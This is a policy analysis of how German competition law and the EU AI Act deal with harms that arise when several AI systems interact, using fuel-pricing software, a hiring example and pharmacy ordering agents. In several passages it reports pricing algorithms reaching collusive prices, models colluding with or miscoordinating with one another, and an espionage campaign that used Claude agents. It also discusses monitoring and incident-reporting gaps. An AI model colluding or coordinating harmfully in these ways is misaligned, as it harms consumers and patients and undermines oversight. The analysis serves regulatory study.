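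A supplier shared by two neighbouring stations would matter in Germany too, because it could see both stations' data and change both programs. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found that electricity bids for batteries moved together more closely when the same company's software prepared them. But Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov therefore call for a census of fuel-pricing software. The Swedish authority's orders to the fuel chains show that an authority can carry one out.

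### What an authority can do when nobody broke the law

Germany's Federal Cartel Office completed a sector inquiry into fuel in 2011, examining the whole market without first accusing a company. It concluded that most stations away from motorways charged more than they would have under effective competition. There was no evidence of an open cartel, so lawmakers introduced a reporting rule instead. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the office's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the prices on to comparison apps.

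In 2023, the office gained a stronger power under section 32f of the German Competition Act. If an inquiry finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition, the office can order companies that contribute to it to change their conduct, even if they have broken no rule. In extreme cases, it can make a powerful company sell part of its business. The European Commission can also run sector inquiries, but only to gather information and publish its findings. To order a change, it must open a case against particular companies under the ordinary rules, which for parallel pricing usually means looking for coordination.

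A remedy that covers every seller can still go wrong. From April 2026, Germany allowed fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), from the Düsseldorf competition research institute DICE, reports that petrol margins then rose by about 6 cents a litre. It compares only two weeks before and after the change, when a war was disturbing oil prices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's explanation is that predictable price changes led to higher average prices.

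### Who could see the harm, and who owned it

The prices in the German study came from the Market Transparency Unit through a comparison service. Assad and colleagues could compare markets with one, two or no adopters only because a law made every station report its prices to the same public body. A single station would have seen only its own profit rise, and a software supplier would have seen only satisfied customers. The public data still had gaps, so the researchers had to combine the pump prices with wholesale prices from a private company and their own estimate of which stations had adopted the software. They had no sales figures.

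But the same transparency also makes price cuts easier to punish, because it gives every pricing program complete and almost instant data on rivals' prices.

No one in Germany had a duty to look for this harm. Station owners could buy the software without studying their neighbours' programs, and suppliers could sell it without studying each other's. The Cartel Office had the price data and the task of protecting competition, but it could choose which markets to investigate. In Sweden, by contrast, the government had instructed the competition authority to examine the fuel market.

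There is a good argument for leaving such cases to competition authorities, because they can demand data from all sellers and the harm doesn't depend on AI. In 2015 Shell promised German loyalty-card holders that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and research cited by Assad and colleagues found that average prices quickly rose. In Sweden, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that the fixed-rule programs used by three of the four large chains also seemed to respond to price cuts faster than human staff did. A duty that covered only learning software would miss these cases.

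Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, take the opposite view. They use the German case to argue that rules for reporting AI incidents should cover harm from several systems acting together, and that outsiders such as researchers should be able to report it. Allowing outside reports fits this case better than a duty on companies alone, since no station or supplier had the evidence to recognise an incident. Competition law might deal with two programs that keep petrol expensive, but it might not apply to the pharmacy agents that leave patients without medicine, since they need not restrict competition.

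## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates individual products, unlike competition law, which looks at markets. Its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which are either safety parts of certain regulated products or systems intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Neither pricing petrol nor ordering medicines is on that list, so these rules would not require a risk assessment of the German pricing programs or the pharmacy agents. Hiring is on the list, but several AI tools can now affect one job application, and some of them fall outside the rules.

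### Three tools and one shortlist

Suppose three companies each sell a tool. The first is a writing agent that helps applicants adapt their CVs. The second is a matching agent, offered by a job board, that suggests vacancies to applicants and shows its suggestions only to them. The third is a screening system that an employer uses to read applications and draw up a shortlist.

The writing agent advises applicants returning to work after a long illness to arrange their experience by skill and leave out the dates, so that employers don't notice a gap and ask about their health. The matching agent sends experienced people mostly to vacancies that require a minimum number of years' experience. For those vacancies, the screening system adds up the years from the dates on the CV. If it finds no dates, it counts no years and rejects the application.

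In this example, all the returning applicants have enough experience, and the screening system shortlists 30 per cent of people with dated CVs, whether or not they have been ill. Out of 100 returning applicants, 40 would apply for vacancies with a minimum experience requirement if they chose for themselves, compared with 90 when they use the matching agent.

| What 100 returning applicants encounter | Number shortlisted |
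|---|---|
| Dated CVs, matching agent, screening system | 30 |
| Undated CVs, own choice of vacancies, screening system | 18 |
| Undated CVs, matching agent, screening system | 3 |
| Undated CVs, matching agent, a recruiter who asks for the missing dates | 30 |

Many of these applicants count as disabled under EU equality law, which prohibits even unintended discrimination in hiring unless the employer can justify the practice behind it. Yet each tool could pass a sensible test. The writing agent's CVs do well with human recruiters, the matching agent finds jobs that suit people's experience, and the screening system treats CVs that include dates the same whether or not they show gaps.

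Rejecting a CV that doesn't show the required experience is an ordinary rule, although treating missing dates as missing experience looks like a defect in hindsight. The rule hurts this group in particular because another company's tool removes the dates from their CVs.

### Classification by purpose

Under Article 6 and Annex III, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The instructions, sales material and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. Annex III covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

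The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, discuss tools very like the three in the example. The screening system is high-risk because it filters and scores applicants. A tool that suggests CV changes only to the applicant is not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that it "may indirectly impact the success of the candidate". The Commission reasons that the applicant starts and manages the tool, outside the employer's control. A job finder that shares its ranking only with the applicant is exempt for the same reason.

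If the job board also ranked applicants for recruiters, or used AI to target job advertisements at particular people, it would be running a high-risk system. The same matching software can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on who receives its results.

Whether the writing agent counts as high-risk also depends on how its provider describes it. If a company markets a general assistant for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will regard those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. The example assumes a tool sold only for writing CVs.

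Drawing the line here makes sense because employers have far more power and information than applicants, and heavy duties on CV tools would burden products that help the weaker side. But it also leaves two of the three companies with none of the duties that follow. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

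### When several modules count as one system

The European Commission's draft guidelines do treat a combination of AI systems as "a single AI system" when the systems form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. For example, software that only organises the information in CVs is normally exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But if a provider builds it into a product that also scores the applicants, the whole product is high-risk, and the provider can't claim the exemption for one module.

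The rule extends to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks this "effectively closes potential avenues for fragmentation". That seems right for a company that splits its own product to avoid the rules. If one supplier sold employers a package of matching and screening agents, its risk assessment would have to cover how the agents work together.

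In the hiring example, nobody combined the three tools. Each provider has its own purpose, and two of them aim to help applicants. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren identifies this as the limit of the rule, which covers components that jointly serve one high-risk purpose but misses risks that emerge between agents under separate control.

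In an intermediate case, the job board and the screening company agree on a data connection, so that the board's match scores reach the employer and affect the shortlist. The two products then seem to form a single system, but the passage on linked modules doesn't settle which company is its provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could clarify this.

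### Postponed until December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as the screening system, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

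The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a later chapter, and the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the provision on incidents, still lists 2 August 2026 as the provision's starting date. But those articles have little effect until the classification rules apply, so Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well.

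Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider puts its screening system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. This exemption is a poor fit for interaction harms because the writing and matching agents could change every week and make an old screening system more harmful without any change to that system's own design.

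### What the provider has to foresee

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider how their products might interact with other systems, including other companies' AI. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with other systems.

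But the part about misuse doesn't help the returning applicants, because misuse means use outside the intended purpose, and the employer is using the screening system exactly as its provider intended. Their case therefore depends on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the risk in normal use.

Nugteren argues that as more companies deploy agents, interaction risks become harder to call unforeseeable. The argument is persuasive for CV screening, because applicants commonly use AI to write their CVs. A careful screening company should therefore include such CVs in its tests.

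The screening company could still miss the harm. Suppose it removes the dates from a random half of its test CVs. The share of applicants shortlisted falls equally for people who have been ill and people who haven't, so a test for discrimination finds nothing. In real use, the missing dates are concentrated among people with a history of illness because of the writing agent's advice, which the screening company doesn't know about.

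Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving adequate technical information. The screening company could send undated CVs to a human recruiter, so its duty still covers this risk, but it would not cover a risk that only the writing agent's provider could reduce.

Health data normally has special legal protection, but providers of high-risk systems may use it to detect and correct bias if they have no adequate alternative and meet strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to providers of other systems, but states that the extension "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". The writing agent's provider is therefore allowed, but not required, to check whether the agent's advice harms people who have been ill.

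One condition is that other parties must not receive or access the data, so the three companies could not use this permission to combine their health data and follow applicants from CV to shortlist. The condition protects people's privacy, but makes it harder to detect a harm that spans several companies.

Technical standards may specify more precisely what Article 9 requires. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. They also report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

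Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. For the screening system, this list would include the employer's personnel database. It could easily omit the writing agent, because the two systems never connect and only a CV passes between them.

### Information along the supply chain

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of another company's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives another system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, if the employer began using the job board's matching agent to choose whom to interview, it would take on all the duties of a provider.

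The Omnibus would then require the job board, as the original provider, to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. The job board can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The Act also requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for use in a high-risk system to have a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also added fines for breaches of these requirements.

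These rules could expose many interaction problems within a product. If the screening company buys its language model from one developer and its CV reader from another, it can use the contracts to find out how each component fails. These contracts matter because, as Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent built on another company's model is regulated both as a model and as a system, and different companies may hold the two sets of duties.

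The three hiring tools don't form a supply chain in this sense. The applicant is the writing agent's customer, and the employer receives the agent's output as an ordinary document. The screening company has no contract with the writing agent's provider and no right to learn how that agent behaves. If the CV counted as a "service" used in the screening system, everyone who sends an employer a document would be a supplier.

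### What the employer has to check

The employer is the deployer of the screening system. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It is responsible for the quality of the input data only as far as it controls them, and applicants control their own CVs.

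The employer has the best view of the result because it has every application. It can see that almost nobody with an undated CV reaches the shortlist for certain vacancies, and it can fix the problem simply by asking a recruiter to read those applications. But it usually doesn't know who has been ill, and there are good reasons it shouldn't ask. If the instructions don't mention undated CVs, the rejections look like normal filtering.

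Employers could in principle set requirements before they buy a system. But Nugteren points out that the Act gives deployers no framework for specifying how a system should behave around other agents, and no standard way to check later that it does. Providers don't have to document such behaviour in enough detail either. A large employer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm will probably accept the standard product.

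Nobody has equivalent duties for the writing agent. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", so an applicant improving her own CV is probably excluded. Even a professional deployer would have no duties under Article 26, because the writing agent isn't high-risk.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that recruits nurses with the screening system must therefore do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to.

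The hospital would have to describe the process in which it uses the system, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and its plans for human oversight and for remedying any harm. This is the Act's most promising assessment for finding interaction harms because it starts with a process and the people in it. A careful hospital might ask how applicants produce their CVs and find its vacancies. But the duty concerns the impact of using one system, and the hospital gets its information mainly from that system's provider.

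The AI Office has to write a questionnaire for these assessments. If it included a question about which other AI tools affect the same decision, hospitals would have a reason to look at those tools, and the law would not have to change. The Omnibus requires only that the questionnaire simplify the work and, where relevant, let deployers refer to their existing data protection assessments.

### A duty to analyse interactions after sale

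The Act addresses interaction between AI systems most clearly in Article 72, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. "Where relevant", this monitoring must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems", and the wording doesn't limit this to systems from the same provider.

So the screening company in the hiring example does have a duty to look for the problem. It could compare the results for dated and undated CVs, and it could restore the dates in a sample of rejected CVs and score them again. If these checks revealed the problem, the company could send undated CVs to a recruiter. Returning applicants would then get a fair chance even if nobody identified the writing agent.

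The duty is weaker when one company's data doesn't show the problem. Article 72 relies on data that deployers provide or that the provider can obtain from other sources. It gives the screening company no right to the writing agent's records and puts no matching duty on that agent's provider. The phrase "where relevant" also lets a company make the first judgement of what is relevant, though it may not know which other systems are involved.

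Nugteren adds that providers have no mechanism for sharing what they find. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening system, and every system slightly lowers an applicant's chances if their CV is undated. Each provider would see a small difference that might be due to chance. An applicant who applied to all ten would face the combined effect, which no provider could measure.

Monitoring also starts only once the system is in use, so some applicants will already have lost their chance of a job. This delay is partly unavoidable, because a provider can't observe how its product interacts with agents that don't exist yet.

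The Commission could make the duty more concrete. By 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for Annex III systems, it must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The original Act would have let it impose a binding template. The Omnibus removed that power to give companies more flexibility, and its preamble describes the new template as voluntary.

### When an incident has to be reported

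Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination in hiring can therefore qualify even if the screening system did not malfunction.

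The provider has to report an incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

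None of this requires the system to be the only cause. With a different rule for undated CVs, the screening system would have shortlisted 30 returning applicants instead of 3, so there is a causal link in the ordinary sense. A provider that knew about the discrimination would probably have to report it. More likely, the provider never finds out, because the harm consists of many separate rejections that each look routine.

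Reports also go to different authorities. Providers of high-risk systems normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", according to the rule as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Nugteren objects that each provider can describe only what is in its own logs, so no single authority receives a complete account.

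National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Since the Omnibus, some providers of high-risk systems also report directly to the AI Office, mainly those that developed the underlying model themselves or whose systems are part of a very large online platform. The Commission could therefore compare reports from different countries and from both levels of the supply chain.

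But it can compare only the reports that exist. In the hiring example, the providers of the writing and matching agents have no duty to report under Article 73. The Commission would at best receive the screening company's account, which would not explain why so many CVs had lost their dates.

### Finding out which agent caused a failure

Even with complete records, it can be hard to establish what went wrong. Nugteren cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI models could find the cause of failures in teams of agents. The models correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step where it went wrong in 14.2 per cent. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs, and marked 15 to 30 per cent of cases as uncertain.

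The step matters because it shows what to correct. If an investigator identifies the right agent but the wrong step, the provider may change something harmless and leave the cause in place.

These percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because models have improved greatly since early 2025. A current one would probably do much better on the same logs. But Zhang and colleagues' investigators could see what the whole team had done, while the screening company has only its own records, and a more capable model can't read logs that it doesn't have.

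The task also assumed that one agent was responsible. In the hiring example, either putting the dates back or having a recruiter read the undated CVs would raise the number shortlisted from 3 to 30. Removing the matching agent would raise it to 18. Since either of the first two changes would prevent the whole harm and the third would prevent part of it, even perfect records would not show that a single agent was responsible. Somebody would have to decide which company should change its product.

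### The dispute over the draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Comments closed on 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that already gives the postponed dates, so the Commission does not appear to have settled how it will treat incidents that involve several systems.

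In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for assuming that one system causes an incident. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can also come from interactions between AI systems. This would help because a company that reads "causal link" narrowly might conclude that it has nothing to report if its own product worked as designed.

They also object that the draft focuses on single occurrences, when harm can build up over many small events. In the hiring example, no single rejection is a serious incident, and the discrimination becomes visible only when somebody counts the rejections. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the espionage campaign that used Claude agents would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because its effect built up over many tasks.

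Better guidance would still not cover the German fuel market, one of their examples, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. They also expected the guidelines to be legally binding, but Commission guidelines normally interpret a law without adding duties to it. New wording could therefore clarify Article 73 but not extend it to other kinds of system. Extending it would take a change to the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission reviews every year and can expand within limits, or a change to the Act itself.

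Their third objection is that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident. Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can still complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but an interaction harm may not involve a breach. A patients' organisation might notice that its members keep failing to get interviews without knowing which AI tools are involved or which rule a provider has broken.

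### Ordering a company to change its system

A market surveillance authority that learned of the harm could demand documents from the screening company, and the Omnibus lets public bodies that enforce equality law request those documents through the authority. Under Article 82, the authority could also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the German Cartel Office's power over disrupted markets, this power doesn't require proof that a company broke a rule.

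The authority could therefore order the screening company to have a person read undated CVs. If other employers used different screening systems with the same rule, the authority would have to examine those systems too. Changing the writing agent's advice might solve the problem for all of them, but the authority could not order that change under Article 82 because the writing agent isn't a high-risk system.

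## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The writing agent in the hiring example isn't a high-risk system, but the AI Act may still regulate the language model inside it. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever products other companies build on them. One model may run inside all three hiring tools, which gives its developer a connection to each of them. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess "systemic risks". This assessment could still miss interaction harms, because the Act defines systemic risk narrowly and the assessment ends in a decision about a single model.

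### Which models the rules cover

The strict duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by activeMind.legal, a model can enter this category by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second. A model can also enter the category if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact".

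*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

One reason for a review is the number of models involved. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that tells providers of these models how to comply. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the risk duties limited to the most advanced models.

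The Commission's power to designate a model for its impact could matter for interaction harms. A modest model that ran the ordering agents of half of Europe's pharmacies might qualify, even if its training took little computing power. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that only one of the Act's criteria for designation concerns computing power. But they also argue that a model qualifies only if it poses a systemic risk as the Act defines one. The Commission would also have to designate each model separately, so this power wouldn't easily cover a harm that fifty small models cause together.

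### A narrow definition of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Interaction harms would fit that general sense well, because research on financial crises concentrates on how banks affect each other.

The EU AI Act has its own definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), which the *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside the duties. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

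Hacker and colleagues describe that last condition as vertical spread, from a model into the products built on it, as when hundreds of hiring tools use the same biased model. The pharmacy orders climbed because of sideways spread, through contact between two supply chains. The condition is easier to meet if both agents run on the same model.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", that may come from developing, selling or using such models. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a duty separate from the Article 73 reports on high-risk systems. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks. These duties have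 applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### What "specific" does to risks from ordinary models

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the word "specific" in the definition. These readings lead to different results for the following two hypothetical risks. In the first, ordering agents cause shortages that harm 5,000 patients in an average year if the agents are built on ordinary models, and 5,500 if they are built on the most advanced ones. In the second, cyberattacks on hospitals harm 500 patients a year if the attackers use ordinary models, and 3,000 if they use the most advanced ones.

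| What has to be specific to the most advanced models | Medicine shortages: 5,000 rising to 5,500 | Attacks on hospitals: 500 rising to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of risk | Not systemic, because ordinary models pose it too | Not systemic, for the same reason |
| The level of risk | Probably not systemic, because advanced models add only 500 | Systemic, because advanced models add 2,500 |
| A capability that those models have, even if others share it | Can be systemic | Can be systemic |

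If the definition required a new kind of risk, almost nothing would meet it, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even biological weapons. The shared-capability reading would cover interaction harms most easily, since the ability to write orders and answer messages would be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer an open definition of that sort, but conclude that the risk-level reading prevails. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which is a matter of degree. According to its preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities, so ordinary text production doesn't count as one.

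On this reading, the shortages could harm more patients than the cyberattacks every year and still fall outside the definition, because only the difference that the advanced models make matters. The baseline also moves, because today's most advanced models will be ordinary in a few years. Hacker and colleagues object that a model could then lose its systemic-risk status even though people use it in the same way and it is just as dangerous.

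An interaction harm therefore counts only if it grows with capability, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed. The most capable model had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task. Lee's markets reached collusive prices with each provider's cheapest model, so that harm does not require the most advanced models.

The shared-capability reading would only add to the risks that the few providers of advanced models have to consider. Providers of ordinary models would still have no duty under Article 55. If all the ordering agents ran on small models that the Commission had not designated, no model provider would have to assess the shortages.

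The experts who chaired the Code's drafting and Hacker and colleagues disagree about how much of this is a fault. The chairs wanted a small group of companies to concentrate on dangers that appear first in the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues accept that the law may limit heavy duties to a few companies, for example to spare small firms or set a clear threshold. But they object to building that limit into the definition, which implies that ordinary models can't cause systemic harm. They note that people have made fake nude pictures with image models well behind the most advanced ones. Their own classification includes risks that arise from several models together.

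### From a list of risks to a decision

The chapter that the chairs drafted is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other providers must show compliance another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta isn't on the list.

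Suppose a signatory expects other companies to build its new model into ordering agents. The signatory first has to identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model". It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then examines the nature and sources of each. It must consider incidents with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. A medicine shortage could be listed as a risk to public health.

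An appendix on sources of risk includes, in its list of model tendencies, "colluding" with other AI models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. These entries closely match the three kinds of failure in Hammond and colleagues' survey. Another list, on how people use the model, includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". A provider that reads the appendix can't easily claim that it hadn't considered other companies' agents.

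The provider then checks its list against the three conditions in Article 3(65). This may remove the medicine shortage, because advanced models contribute too little to it. Four risks stay on every provider's list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. These four do not include collusive prices or unfairly shared medicines.

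For every risk that remains, the provider writes scenarios of how the risk could occur. One scenario might describe hundreds of ordering agents that all inflate their orders during a shortage. The provider then gathers general information, including what other models on the market can do, and tests its own model. The tests must suit the risk, reproduce the tools and software that customers are likely to use, and include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. The Code lists simulations as one possible method. A provider could connect an ordering agent to a simulated wholesaler that divides its stock in proportion to orders, and would soon see the orders climb towards 250 boxes.

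The provider uses these results to estimate how likely and severe the harm is, then compares the risk with tiers it set in advance. It must make the tiers measurable and define them "in terms of model capabilities". For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to break into a well-protected network without human help. The provider may add the model's tendencies and risk estimates to the definition. For risks outside the compulsory four, it may use another test if tiers aren't suitable, such as whether every pharmacy in the simulation receives at least half of what it needs.

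Finally, the provider decides whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for what it may have missed. It may go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. One of the Code's eight examples of safeguards is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools that monitor incidents. A provider can choose other safeguards.

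### What a decision about one model leaves out

Suppose the models in the pharmacy chain's agent and the wholesaler's agent come from different companies. Each provider tests its own model, mostly with partners that cause no trouble, and judges the risk acceptable. Both decisions are defensible, but the Code doesn't require anyone to combine the two assessments or test the models together.

The Code encourages some cooperation. Its preamble recognises the advantages of sharing test methods and computing infrastructure, and mentions agreements to exchange information about risks. The Code also allows one report to cover several models when a reader couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others. That provision looks suited to related models from a single company, and signatories can choose whether to use it.

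Outside testers could partly fill this gap. Signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. An evaluator with access from two providers could run their models against each other. But the Code doesn't call for such tests, and evaluators get access to study the risks of each model on its own.

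The exception for similar models is less reliable for risks from interactions than for risks from dangerous knowledge. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than an earlier one on relevant tests, involves no materially different scenarios and has no known differences that would raise the risk. A model that knows less about viruses is probably less useful to someone making a weapon, but a less capable model isn't necessarily safer when it interacts with other models. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, a smaller model followed a larger one's lead, and the markup stayed almost as high as with two equal models.

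Withdrawing a model may also achieve little. If the provider of the chain's model stopped selling to pharmacies, the chain could switch to a rival's model and give it the same instructions. The provider would lose customers, and the patients would be no better off. Withholding a model does prevent harm when it is the only one able to help with weapons.

### Whether the Code already obliges providers to consider interactions

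There is a good case that the Code covers risks from interactions between AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that its focus explicitly includes coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems. The Code's list of risk sources would have little purpose if a provider could ignore half its entries. The Code also instructs signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and to take precautions where the science is incomplete.

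The opposing argument relies on the phrase "stemming from the model". On this view, each provider must examine what its own model contributes, which includes testing it for a tendency to collude, and whoever builds or runs the agents is responsible for the remaining risk. A provider can't know every agent its model will interact with. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves stress that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is part of a particular agent, with particular tools and surroundings.

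Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), two of the same three researchers, treat the question as open in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They ask how providers should deal with harms that emerge between agents when no single output is harmful. They find that the Code acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on "whether model providers bear any responsibility" for them. They want the AI Office to issue guidance because providers' duties already apply.

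The wider interpretation is most convincing for the four risks that every provider must assess. Jones and colleagues showed that a strong model and a weak one can together write code with security flaws that neither would usually produce alone. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks, and the Code requires providers' tests to match the methods of the people likely to misuse the model. The provider of the strong model should therefore test that combination, even though another company made the weak one.

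The narrower interpretation better describes what will probably happen with the pharmacy agents. The provider has to look for risks that involve other systems, but it can then conclude that the shortage isn't specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see the same weakness in the Code's treatment of discrimination. Discrimination can be considered under the general list, but it isn't one of the four compulsory risks, so it is uncertain whether providers will consider it.

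There is little public evidence of what providers do. Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in the system cards available in August 2026. But signatories give the AI Office fuller reports than they publish, so some may have done more of this testing. The AI Office is better placed than any provider to notice risks from combinations of models, because it receives reports from all signatories.

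### What the AI Office may investigate

Articles 90 to 92 let EU bodies look for risks themselves. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask a provider for its risk documents and other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement and notes that a provider can be fined if it doesn't answer or gives misleading information.

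The AI Office may also test a model directly under Article 92 of the Act, either when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

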